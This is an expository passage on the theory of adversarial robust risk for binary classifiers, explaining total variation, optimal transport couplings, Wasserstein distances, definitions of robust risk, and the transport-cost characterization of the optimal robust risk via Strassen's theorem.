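# Adversarial robust risk and the distance between class distributions

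## Classes as distributions, and how to measure the distance between them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Adversarial robust risk is a classifier's error rate when an adversary may alter every input by up to a fixed distance. Better training can remove the part of this error that comes from the classifier, but not the part that comes from the data. When examples from two classes are close together, the adversary can make them identical, and no classifier can then label both correctly. The size of this unavoidable error depends on how far apart the two classes are, and the right notion of distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another as efficiently as possible.

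Stronger attacks broke most of the defences that researchers proposed, so in 2019 two groups asked how much of the error no classifier could avoid. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, both used a transport cost between the two classes to answer this.

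### Classifiers, classes and the adversary

A classifier $h$ assigns a label to every possible input. When the only labels are 0 and 1, $h$ is determined by the set $A$ of inputs that get label 1, because all inputs in the complement $A^c$ get label 0. This description applies equally to a neural network with millions of weights and a hand-written lookup table. The 0-1 loss is 1 when the classifier's label differs from the true label and 0 when they agree, so its average is the error rate.

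Inputs with the same label vary, which is why the theory treats each class as a probability distribution over inputs. $P_0$ is the class distribution for label 0 and $P_1$ the one for label 1. The two may overlap. The same scrawl can be one writer's 3 and another writer's 8, and then even a perfect reader will sometimes be wrong. The priors are the shares of the two classes in the population. Under equal priors, which hold here unless the text says otherwise, each class has probability one half and the ordinary error rate is

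$$R_0(A) = \tfrac12 P_0(A) + \tfrac12 P_1(A^c).$$

The adversary enters after training. In the setting of Bhagoji and colleagues, the adversary receives a labelled example $(x, y)$, sees both parts, picks a replacement $x'$ near $x$ and hands only $x'$ to the classifier. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between $x$ and $x'$ that the rules allow. It needs a norm to go with it: the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one pixel. Robust risk, in its plain form, is the expected worst loss within the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input:

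$$R_\varepsilon(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{h(x') \neq y\}\Big].$$

The expression inside the brackets is 1 as soon as the ball contains a single point with the wrong label. An example therefore counts as correct only if the classifier gives the right label everywhere in its ball. (Rival definitions exist, and they differ in what they take the true label of $x'$ to be.)

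For example, suppose class 1 always produces the number 0, class 0 always produces the number 5, and the classifier gives label 1 to every number up to 2. With a budget of 1, the adversary can move 0 only as far as 1 and 5 only as far as 4, so both are still classified correctly and the robust risk is zero. With a budget of 2.5, the adversary can get 0 misclassified by moving it to 2.5, but 5 is still classified correctly even when moved to 2.5, so the robust risk is 1/2. With a budget of 3, the adversary can also move 5 to 2, which gets label 1, so the robust risk is 1.

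That last value is worse than coin-tossing only because the classifier is poorly suited to that budget. A classifier that always answers 0 is right on class 0 and wrong on class 1 whatever the adversary does, so its robust risk under equal priors is 1/2. The optimal robust risk $R^*_\varepsilon$, the lowest robust risk that any classifier can reach, therefore never exceeds 1/2 under equal priors. At budget zero the adversary cannot change the input, so the optimal robust risk equals the Bayes risk, the lowest ordinary error rate.

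### Total variation and the Bayes risk

One distance between distributions settles the Bayes risk completely. The total variation distance (TV) between $P_0$ and $P_1$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \sup_A |P_0(A) - P_1(A)|.$$

The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that some set separates completely. Two other formulas give the same number, and we can illustrate them with an example that has only three possible inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$.

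| Input | $P_0$ | $P_1$ | $P_0 - P_1$ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $b$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The set with the largest difference is $\{a\}$, where the gap is 0.4, so the total variation is 0.4. Adding up the absolute differences gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and half of that is again 0.4. For distributions with densities $p_0$ and $p_1$ the corresponding formula is

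$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \tfrac12\int |p_0(x)-p_1(x)|\,dx.$$

Let $E$ be the region where $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$. Both densities integrate to 1, so the surplus of $P_0$ over $P_1$ inside $E$ equals the surplus of $P_1$ over $P_0$ outside it, and each is half of $\int |p_0 - p_1|$. No set $A$ gives a larger $P_0(A) - P_1(A)$ than $E$ does, because adding points from outside $E$ or dropping points from inside it cannot increase the difference.

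Nielsen and Sun (2018), in *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures*, rewrite the integral in a way that is often handier. For any two non-negative numbers, half their absolute difference equals their average minus the smaller one. Applying this at every $x$ and integrating gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1) = 1 - \int \min(p_0(x),p_1(x))\,dx,$$

so total variation is whatever remains after one removes the mass that the two distributions share. In the table the shared mass is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.

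The remaining formula uses a coupling, a joint distribution of a pair $(X, Y)$ in which $X$ on its own follows $P_0$ and $Y$ on its own follows $P_1$. There are usually many couplings, because the two class distributions fix how often each value occurs but not which values occur together. Total variation is the smallest probability of a mismatch, $X \neq Y$, over all of them. To see that no coupling can go lower, take any set $A$:

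$$P_0(A) - P_1(A) = \Pr[X\in A] - \Pr[Y\in A] \le \Pr[X\in A,\ Y\notin A] \le \Pr[X\neq Y].$$

A coupling reaches the bound if it pairs the shared mass with itself. In the example, 0.2 at $a$, 0.3 at $b$ and 0.1 at $c$ stay where they are. $P_0$ has 0.4 left over at $a$, and $P_1$ lacks 0.1 at $b$ and 0.3 at $c$, so the leftover mass goes there and the mismatch is exactly 0.4. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) shows that on finite spaces, every coupling with the lowest mismatch keeps exactly the shared mass in place. Such couplings can differ in how they pair the leftover mass.

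The link with classification now takes two lines. Start from the error rate of the classifier that gives label 1 on $A$, and replace $P_1(A^c)$ with $1 - P_1(A)$:

$$R_0(A) = \tfrac12\big[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac12\big[1 - (P_1(A) - P_0(A))\big].$$

The best classifier makes the difference $P_1(A) - P_0(A)$ as large as possible, and its largest value is the total variation. Hence

$$R^*_0 = \tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\big).$$

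For the three inputs, this gives a Bayes risk of 0.3. We can check this by counting errors directly. The best classifier answers 0 on $a$ and 1 on $b$ and $c$, so it misclassifies the class 1 examples at $a$, contributing half of 0.2, and the class 0 examples at $b$ and $c$, contributing half of 0.4. With unequal priors $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, the same reasoning gives a Bayes risk of $\int \min(\pi_0p_0,\pi_1p_1)$, which total variation alone no longer determines.

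Nielsen and Sun also prove that lumping inputs together can never increase total variation, so it cannot make the classes easier to separate. If a sensor cannot distinguish $a$ from $b$, the distributions become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), their total variation falls to 0.3, and the Bayes risk rises to 0.35. Total variation has no closed form for mixtures of Gaussians, so in practice people approximate it by numerical integration or random sampling.

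### Moving mass: couplings and optimal transport

Total variation takes into account whether two inputs differ, but not how far apart they are. If all of one class is at the point 0 and all of the other is at 0.001, their total variation is 1. It is still 1 if the second class is at 1,000 instead. This limitation matters when there is an adversary, because the adversary's power depends on the distance between inputs.

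Optimal transport takes into account how far apart points are. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, trace the subject to a 1781 memoir in which Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume at the lowest cost. Monge's version looks for a map that sends each starting point to one destination. Such a map may not exist. If all the sand lies at 0 and half of it has to end up at −1 and half at 1, no map works, because a map sends everything at 0 to a single place. Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem in 1942 by letting the mass at one point split among several destinations. A transport plan is then a coupling. *Coupling and Applications* (2010) describes it as a shipping scheme, in which the joint probability of $x$ and $y$ is the amount of goods to send from $x$ to $y$, and the two class distributions are the stock at the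 start and the demand at the end.

Given a cost $c(x, y)$ for moving one unit of mass from $x$ to $y$, the optimal transport cost is the lowest average cost over all couplings,

$$C(P_0,P_1) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P_0,P_1)} \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\,[c(X,Y)],$$

where $\Pi(P_0, P_1)$ stands for the set of couplings. That set is never empty, since one can always draw $X$ and $Y$ independently. With the cost that charges 1 whenever $x \neq y$ and nothing otherwise, the formula returns total variation. A more tolerant cost, which charges 1 only for pairs further apart than twice the budget, turns out to fix the optimal robust risk.

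If the cost is the distance itself, or a power of it, the result is a Wasserstein distance. For $p \ge 1$,

$$W_p(P_0,P_1) = \Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P_0,P_1)} \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\,[d(X,Y)^p]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

$W_1$, also called the earth mover's distance, is the average distance that the mass has to travel. Larger values of $p$ give long moves more weight, and in the limit only the longest move counts. $W_\infty$ is the smallest $\delta$ for which some coupling moves all the mass, except a share of probability zero, by at most $\delta$. $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows, so $W_1 \le W_2 \le \dots \le W_\infty$.

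Different costs can favour different couplings. Suppose the three inputs from the table lie on a line, with $a$ at 0, $b$ at 1 and $c$ at 3. The coupling with the lowest mismatch sends 0.1 from $a$ to $b$ and 0.3 from $a$ to $c$, for an average distance of 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. Another coupling sends 0.4 from $a$ to $b$ and 0.3 from $b$ to $c$. Its average distance is also 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1, but it moves more mass (0.7 instead of 0.4), and the longest distance any mass moves is shorter (2 instead of 3). No coupling can reduce that longest distance below 2, because $c$ must receive mass and its nearest neighbour is 2 away. So $W_\infty$ is 2, but the coupling that attains it does not minimise the mismatch, as total variation requires.

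Kantorovich duality makes it possible to confirm that an average of 1 is the lowest possible without checking every coupling. It uses two functions, $f$ and $g$, that give every point a score, with $g(y)$ exceeding $f(x)$ by no more than the cost of moving mass from $x$ to $y$. Because this holds for each pair in a coupling, the average of $g$ under one class minus the average of $f$ under the other cannot exceed the average cost of any coupling. Kantorovich's theorem states that the largest such difference equals the lowest transport cost. As *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) sets out, the theorem holds for costs that are lower semicontinuous, a mild condition that rules out sudden upward jumps in the limit.

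For $W_1$ a single function is enough, provided that its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them. On the line, we can use each point's position as its score. The average position is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 under $P_0$ and 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6 under $P_1$. The difference of 1 equals the average transport cost of both plans, which proves that no plan has a lower average cost.

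Duality also connects transport to classification. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that for total variation, the scores can be restricted to 0 and 1. A function with only those two values defines a set $A$, and therefore a classifier. Finding the coupling with the lowest transport cost and finding the best classifier are then dual problems. Any coupling gives a lower bound on the lowest achievable error, and any classifier gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, both the coupling and the classifier are optimal. Pydi and Jog note that the classic duality formula does not apply to $W_\infty$, because it measures the maximum distance that mass is moved rather than an average cost.

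### Two classes that touch

An example from Pydi and Jog compares these quantities. Class 1 is all at the point 0, and class 0 is uniform on the interval [0, 1]. The two classes are equally likely.

The total variation between the two classes is 1, because the set containing only the point 0 has probability 1 under class 1 and probability 0 under class 0, whose uniform distribution gives no mass to any single point. The Bayes risk is therefore 0, and it is achieved by the classifier that predicts class 1 at the point 0 and class 0 everywhere else, which errs with probability 0. The integral formula gives the same total variation, but class 1 has no density with respect to length alone, so both densities must be taken with respect to length plus a unit mass at 0. Each class then contributes 1 to the integral, which makes the integral 2 and the total variation half of that.

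For the Wasserstein distances there is nothing to optimise. All of class 1 lies at one point, so every coupling must pair each class 0 example $x$ with 0, at distance $x$. (Monge's map exists in one direction only: it can collapse the interval onto the point, but it cannot spread the point over the interval.) The average distance is

$$W_1(P_0,P_1) = \int_0^1 x\,dx = \tfrac12,$$

and the general formula is $W_p = (1/(p+1))^{1/p}$. That gives about 0.58 for $p = 2$, 0.79 for $p = 10$ and 0.95 for $p = 100$, on the way to $W_\infty = 1$. The limit is the distance from 0 to the far end of the interval, which the examples close to 1 have to cover whatever the rest do.

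The total variation distance between these two classes is therefore as large as possible, yet there is no gap between them. For every $\delta$ up to 1, a share $\delta$ of class 0 lies within distance $\delta$ of class 1. The error-free classifier relies on a single point, and even the smallest perturbation can move all of class 1 off that point.

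## Choosing the definition of robust risk and the adversary

How much error an adversary can cause depends on which label counts as correct for an altered input, what the adversary may alter, and how one measures the size of an alteration. Researchers have chosen differently, and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues pointed out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that different quantities sometimes share a name.

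### Which label counts as correct

Suppose that a function $c$ gives the true label of every input, including inputs that never occur in the data. When the adversary moves $x$ to $x'$, one can compare the classifier's answer $h(x')$ with the true label of the original input, $c(x)$, or with the true label at the new position, $c(x')$. Gourdeau and colleagues call the resulting error rates constant-in-the-ball risk and exact-in-the-ball risk:

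$$R^C_\varepsilon(h) = \Pr_x\big[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x')\neq c(x)\big], \qquad R^E_\varepsilon(h) = \Pr_x\big[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x')\neq c(x')\big].$$

Here $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the same quantities corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk. They also describe prediction-change risk, which compares $h(x')$ with the classifier's prediction on the original input and ignores the true label.

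The three can differ considerably. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the true label is 1 for inputs of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.1.

| Risk | Error when | True labelling function | Classifier that always answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-in-the-ball | $h(x')\neq c(x)$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Exact-in-the-ball | $h(x')\neq c(x')$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Prediction-change | $h(x')\neq h(x)$ | 0.2 | 0 |

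The adversary can push any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the boundary at 0.5. The true labelling function gets all of these inputs wrong if the standard is the original label (constant-in-the-ball risk), but none wrong if the standard is the label at the new position (exact-in-the-ball risk). With a budget of 0.3, its constant-in-the-ball risk rises to 0.6, which is worse than the 0.5 of a classifier that ignores its input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the adversary can reach the whole space. A constant function then minimises constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true labelling function minimises exact-in-the-ball risk. For parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, a budget of a single bit is enough to give the true function a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1,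 because flipping any one of those bits changes the label.

Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues both prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition for this reason. If an input has really crossed into the other class, a classifier that gives it the new label has made no mistake. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts that definition because its learning problems have much of their probability near the boundary, which is where the two definitions disagree. The drawback is that one needs the true label at every point the adversary can reach, whereas constant-in-the-ball risk needs only the labels that come with the data. If no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, the two risks coincide. (Whether that holds for images depends on the budget.)

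Neither risk is always larger. Suppose all the data lie at 0 and 10, the true label changes at 1, the classifier's label changes at 5, and the budget is 2. The classifier is correct at both data points and constant within distance 2 of each, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is zero. But the adversary can move the point at 0 to 1.5, where the classifier still gives the label it gave at 0 although the true label has changed, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is positive.

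A minimum risk of zero is also of little use to a learner who cannot find the function that attains it. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with bit strings whose first two bits always agree. The true label is either the first bit or the second, and no amount of data can show which. The adversary can flip one of these two bits to make the candidate labels disagree, and any classifier then contradicts one of them. The classifier's exact-in-the-ball risks against the two candidates add up to at least 1, so the risk is at least 1/2 against one of them.

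One can also derive lower bounds on exact-in-the-ball risk from the errors a classifier already makes. Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of $n$ bits, all equally likely, and classifiers that err on 1% of them. An adversary who can flip about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits can raise the error of any such classifier to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors before the attack.

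The transport results concern constant-in-the-ball risk and apply to every classifier, including the true labelling function. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) states this explicitly. Constant-in-the-ball risk matches the expected worst loss in the ball, and it still makes sense when the classes overlap and no labelling function $c$ exists, because each example has its own label. From here on, "robust risk" means constant-in-the-ball risk.

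### Giving the worst case a probability

Let $A$ again be the set of inputs that get label 1. The adversary can cause an error on a class 0 example exactly when the example lies within $\varepsilon$ of some point in $A$. These examples form the Minkowski enlargement of $A$, which is the union of the balls around its points, and the robust risk becomes

$$R_\varepsilon(A) = \tfrac12 P_0(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}) + \tfrac12 P_1\big((A^c)^{\oplus\varepsilon}\big), \qquad A^{\oplus\varepsilon} = \bigcup_{a\in A} B_\varepsilon(a).$$

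This formula assumes that the enlarged sets have probabilities. Probability distributions are usually defined on the Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. The enlargement is a union over all the points of $A$, usually uncountably many, and Pydi and Jog prove that it can fail to be Borel even when $A$ is Borel. This problem never arises for a neural network that applies a threshold to a continuous score, since its region $A$ is open or closed, but a theorem about the best of all classifiers must also cover classifiers for which it does arise.

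In their 2019 paper, Pydi and Jog allowed only closed sets $A$, which contain their boundary and have closed enlargements. They later proved that the lowest risk over closed sets equals the lowest risk over all Borel sets. Another option is to replace the enlargement with the set of all points whose distance from $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$. That set is always closed, but it can include points that the adversary cannot move into $A$. For example, if $A$ is the open interval (0, 1), the point $-\varepsilon$ is at distance $\varepsilon$ from $A$, but a move of length $\varepsilon$ takes it only to 0, which is outside $A$. In Euclidean space, the set of such points has zero volume, so the two versions give the same risk whenever both class distributions have densities.

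One can instead keep the enlargement and assign probabilities to more sets. The universal σ-algebra consists of the sets that are measurable under every finite Borel measure after that measure is extended to all subsets of its null sets. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that in Euclidean space, enlarging a set in this σ-algebra gives another set in it. One can therefore enlarge and shrink a region repeatedly in a proof, and the resulting set will still have a well-defined probability.

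*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) avoids the difficulty by using open balls, which require the adversary to move each point by strictly less than the budget. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) also uses open balls and calls measurability trivial in that case. However, the lowest risks for open and closed balls can differ at some budgets, according to *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023). For example, suppose the classes are at 0 and 5 and the budget is exactly 2.5. The adversary can move both classes to 2.5 with closed balls, so the lowest risk is 1/2, but it cannot make them meet with open balls, so the lowest risk is 0.

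Pydi and Jog's 2019 paper also describes the adversary by a random perturbation kernel, a rule that assigns to each labelled example a probability distribution over replacements. The rule must depend measurably on the input, and the replacement must stay within the budget with probability 1. Each kernel has an ordinary expected loss, and the robust risk is the supremum of these losses over kernels, so no enlarged set is needed. Pydi and Jog showed in 2022 that randomness gives the adversary no advantage against a fixed classifier, because for any Borel set $A$ a deterministic map within the budget causes as many errors as any kernel.

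### Whether a best classifier exists

Without an adversary, choosing the more probable label at each input separately gives the best classifier. This fails with an adversary, because the label at one point affects every example within $\varepsilon$ of it.

The point and the interval illustrate the difference at a budget of 0.3. The classifier that gives label 1 only at 0 now has a risk of 0.65. The adversary moves all of class 1 off the point, which adds 0.5, and moves onto it the 30% of class 0 that lies within reach, which adds 0.15. Giving up label 1 altogether lowers the risk to 0.5. Extending label 1 to the whole interval from −0.3 to 0.3 lowers it to 0.3, because class 1 is then safe and only the 60% of class 0 below 0.6 is exposed. No classifier does better. The adversary can move all of class 1 and that same 60% of class 0 to the point 0.3, and whichever label the classifier gives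 there, it loses at least 0.3. (The transport formula gives the same value.)

Awasthi and colleagues prove a general version of the first improvement. They show that removing label 1 from every point that isn't in some ball of radius $\varepsilon$ labeled entirely 1 never increases a classifier's robust risk. Label 1 at these points doesn't protect any class 1 example, but it can let the adversary cause errors by moving class 0 examples there.

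Their main theorem states that a classifier with the lowest robust risk exists in Euclidean space, for balls in any norm, if at least one class distribution has a density. To prove it, they start from a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the lowest value, pick a subsequence along which the enlarged regions converge except on a set of zero volume, and show that the limiting classifier's risk is no higher than that value. The extended version is more reliable than the one published at NeurIPS in 2021, which contained errors and omitted the density condition. Pydi and Jog prove existence in Euclidean space without that condition, using capacities, which are set functions that generalise probabilities. For more general metric spaces, they guarantee only classifiers whose risk is arbitrarily close to the lowest value.

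There can be many optimal classifiers. With the classes at 0 and 5 and a budget of 1, the region labelled 1 can extend to any point from 1 to 3, and the risk is zero each time. The union and intersection of two optimal regions are always optimal too, as *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) sets out. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), two optimal classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set between their intersection and their union is also optimal, which is true of the thresholds 1 and 3. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows how to construct the smallest and largest optimal regions from a function that plays the role of the probability of label 1 after an optimal attack. The smallest region is where this function exceeds 1/2, and the largest also includes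 the points where it equals 1/2.

### Moving points or moving a distribution

A perturbation kernel turns each class distribution into a new one, and the classifier receives inputs only from the new ones. One can therefore let the adversary choose the new distributions $P_0'$ and $P_1'$ directly and limit their distance from the originals. If the limit is a $W_\infty$ distance of at most $\varepsilon$ for each class, the result is exactly the robust risk:

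$$R_\varepsilon(A) = \sup_{\substack{W_\infty(P_0,P_0')\le\varepsilon\\ W_\infty(P_1,P_1')\le\varepsilon}} \tfrac12P_0'(A) + \tfrac12P_1'(A^c).$$

The first of the two directions in Pydi and Jog's proof starts with a kernel that respects the budget. For each class, the original input and its replacement form a coupling of the old and new distributions. The input and its replacement are at most $\varepsilon$ apart with probability 1, so the $W_\infty$ distance between the distributions is at most $\varepsilon$. The loss depends only on the label and the replacement, so the risk stays the same.

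The other direction starts with a new distribution within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. For every positive whole number $n$, some coupling of the two distributions moves no mass further than $\varepsilon + 1/n$. By compactness, a subsequence of these couplings converges to a coupling that moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$. The conditional distributions of this limiting coupling, given each original input $x$, form a kernel that stays within the budget and produces the new distribution.

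Replacing $W_\infty$ with $W_p$ makes the adversary stronger, because $W_p$ never exceeds $W_\infty$ and so the $W_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius. For $p = 1$, $\varepsilon$ limits only the average distance that examples are moved, so the adversary can leave some examples in place and move others a long way.

For the point and the interval at a budget of 0.3, the pointwise adversary forces a risk of 0.3 and the $W_1$ adversary forces 1/2. The $W_1$ adversary moves each class 0 example $x$ to $x/2$ and spreads class 1 evenly from the point 0 over the interval [0, 0.5]. The average move is 0.25 in each class. Both classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier errs half the time. The pointwise adversary cannot make these moves at a budget of 0.3 because class 0 examples near 1 move by almost 0.5. The $W_1$ adversary can force a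 risk of 1/2 from a budget of 0.25 onwards, while the pointwise adversary needs 0.5, the budget at which every example can reach the midpoint of the interval.

Optimising against such an adversary is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against a whole set of distributions around the observed one. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, study it for the 0-1 loss, with one average budget for the whole labelled data set and no changes to the labels. They use a duality result that expresses the worst-case error through the margin $m$, the distance from an example to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong:

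$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} \Pr_Q[\text{error}] = \inf_{t>0}\Big\{\varepsilon t + \mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\,1-t\,m)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a finite data set and a small enough budget, this reduces to the share of examples that the classifier already gets wrong plus $\varepsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the smallest margin among the rest. With the classes again at 0 and 5 and a budget of 0.5, the pointwise adversary cannot cause any errors against a threshold at 1 or at 2.5. The $W_1$ adversary can cause an error of 0.5/1 = 0.5 against the threshold at 1, by moving all of class 1 just past it, but only 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 against the threshold at 2.5. So when the budget is small, minimising the worst-case error under $W_1$ means choosing the widest margin, whereas under the pointwise model, widening the margin beyond the budget makes no difference.

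There is also a statistical reason to use $W_p$ instead of $W_\infty$. Pydi and Jog note that no $W_\infty$ ball of finite radius around a finite sample contains a population distribution with unbounded support. The choice matters less for lower bounds on robust risk, because any lower bound against the pointwise adversary also holds against a $W_p$ adversary with the same budget for each class.

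### How the norm decides which inputs are close

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the norm part of the definition of an adversarial example. In a normed space, the adversary can make two inputs that are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart identical by moving both to their midpoint. Changing the norm changes which pairs meet this condition.

Suppose class 1 lies at (0, 0) and class 0 is split equally between (3, 0) and (2, 2). The table compares the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms with the $\ell_1$ norm, which sums the absolute changes in the coordinates.

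| Norm | Distance from (0, 0) to (3, 0) | Distance from (0, 0) to (2, 2) | Lowest robust risk, ε = 1.2 | Lowest robust risk, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $\ell_2$ | 3 | 2.83 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The point (3, 0) is closer to class 1 than (2, 2) is under $\ell_1$, but farther under the other norms. At a budget of 1.2, only the $\ell_\infty$ adversary can make any of class 0 coincide with class 1. It reaches the half at (2, 2), and the best classifier misclassifies that half, a quarter of all examples. At a budget of 1.5, the $\ell_1$ adversary reaches the half at (3, 0), while the other two reach all of class 0.

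The gap between norms widens with the number of coordinates. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm but $28\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, so equal budgets in the two norms define very different adversaries.

The rule of twice the budget also depends on there being a midpoint between any two points. Every normed vector space has these midpoints, but strings of bits may not. For example, two strings that differ in one bit are at distance 1, which is twice a budget of 0.5, but an adversary with that budget cannot make them identical because it cannot flip any bit.

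## Turning the lowest robust risk into a transport cost

Without an adversary, the lowest error rate for two equally likely classes is $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, and total variation is the transport cost that charges 1 for every pair of points that differ. The same formula holds with an adversary if the cost ignores short distances. The threshold transport cost is

$$D_\varepsilon(P_0,P_1) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P_0,P_1)} \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\big[d(X,Y) > 2\varepsilon\big],$$

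the smallest share of mass that a coupling has to pair at a distance greater than $2\varepsilon$. Bhagoji and colleagues and Pydi and Jog both proved in 2019 that it determines the optimal robust risk:

$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac12\big(1 - D_\varepsilon(P_0,P_1)\big).$$

An example with four points on the number line illustrates each step of the proof. Class 1 has half its mass at 0 and half at 2, class 0 has half at 1 and half at 9, and the budget is 1. Pairs at most 2 apart therefore have zero transport cost. The point 9 is at least 7 away from both points of class 1, so the half of class 0 located there has a positive cost under every coupling. Pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 9 adds no other cost, so $D$ is 1/2 and the lowest robust risk is 1/4. Without an adversary, the lowest risk would be zero because the four points are distinct.

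### Why no classifier can beat the bound

If an example $x$ from class 0 and an example $y$ from class 1 are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart in a normed space, the adversary can move either one to their midpoint. The classifier's label there is wrong for one of them, so the classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of the two.

Let $e_0(x)$ be 1 if the adversary can cause an error on the class 0 example $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $e_1(y)$ be the same for class 1. For every pair of points,

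$$e_0(x) + e_1(y) \ge \mathbf 1\{d(x,y)\le 2\varepsilon\}.$$

Now average both sides over any coupling of the two classes. The average of $e_0$ depends only on $P_0$ and the average of $e_1$ only on $P_1$, so the left side is twice the robust risk of the classifier, however the coupling pairs the points:

$$2R_\varepsilon(A) \ge \Pr\big[d(X,Y)\le 2\varepsilon\big].$$

This bound holds for every classifier and every coupling. It is strongest for the coupling that pairs the most mass within $2\varepsilon$, where its right side equals $1-D_\varepsilon$, so $R^*_\varepsilon \ge \tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$.

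### Strassen's theorem

To find a classifier that reaches the bound, we need a formula for $D$ in terms of sets, because a classifier is a set. Volker Strassen published the result that provides it in 1965. Let $A^{2\varepsilon}$ be the set of points at distance at most $2\varepsilon$ from $A$. Then

$$D_\varepsilon(P_0,P_1) = \sup_{A\ \text{closed}} \big\{P_1(A) - P_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big\}.$$

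Think of $A$ as a group of class 1 examples. All the class 0 partners that they could have at no cost lie in $A^{2\varepsilon}$. If class 1 has more mass in $A$ than class 0 has in $A^{2\varepsilon}$, the surplus has to find partners further away. In symbols, for any coupling,

$$P_1(A) = \Pr[Y\in A] \le \Pr[X\in A^{2\varepsilon}] + \Pr[d(X,Y)>2\varepsilon],$$

so no surplus can exceed $D$. With the four points and $A=\{0,2\}$, the set $A^{2\varepsilon}$ is the interval from −2 to 4. Class 1 has mass 1 in $A$ and class 0 has mass 1/2 in the interval, so the surplus is 1/2, which equals $D$. The set $\{2\}$ has no surplus, since class 0 has a mass of 1/2 at the point 1 to offer it.

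The harder half of the theorem is that the surpluses come arbitrarily close to $D$. Pydi and Jog prove it in 2022 by starting with finitely many points, where finding the best coupling is a linear programme. The dual programme is Kantorovich duality for finitely many points. It gives each class 1 point a score $w_i$ and each class 0 point a score $v_j$, all between 0 and 1 and with $w_i - v_j$ at most the cost of the pair, and it maximises

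$$\sum_i p_i w_i - \sum_j q_j v_j,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the masses of the points. Because every cost is 0 or 1, some optimal solution uses only the numbers 0 and 1. The class 1 points with $w_i=1$ form the set $A$. The constraint then forces $v_j=1$ at every class 0 point within $2\varepsilon$ of $A$, and $v_j=0$ is best everywhere else. The value of the programme is therefore exactly $P_1(A)-P_0(A^{2\varepsilon})$.

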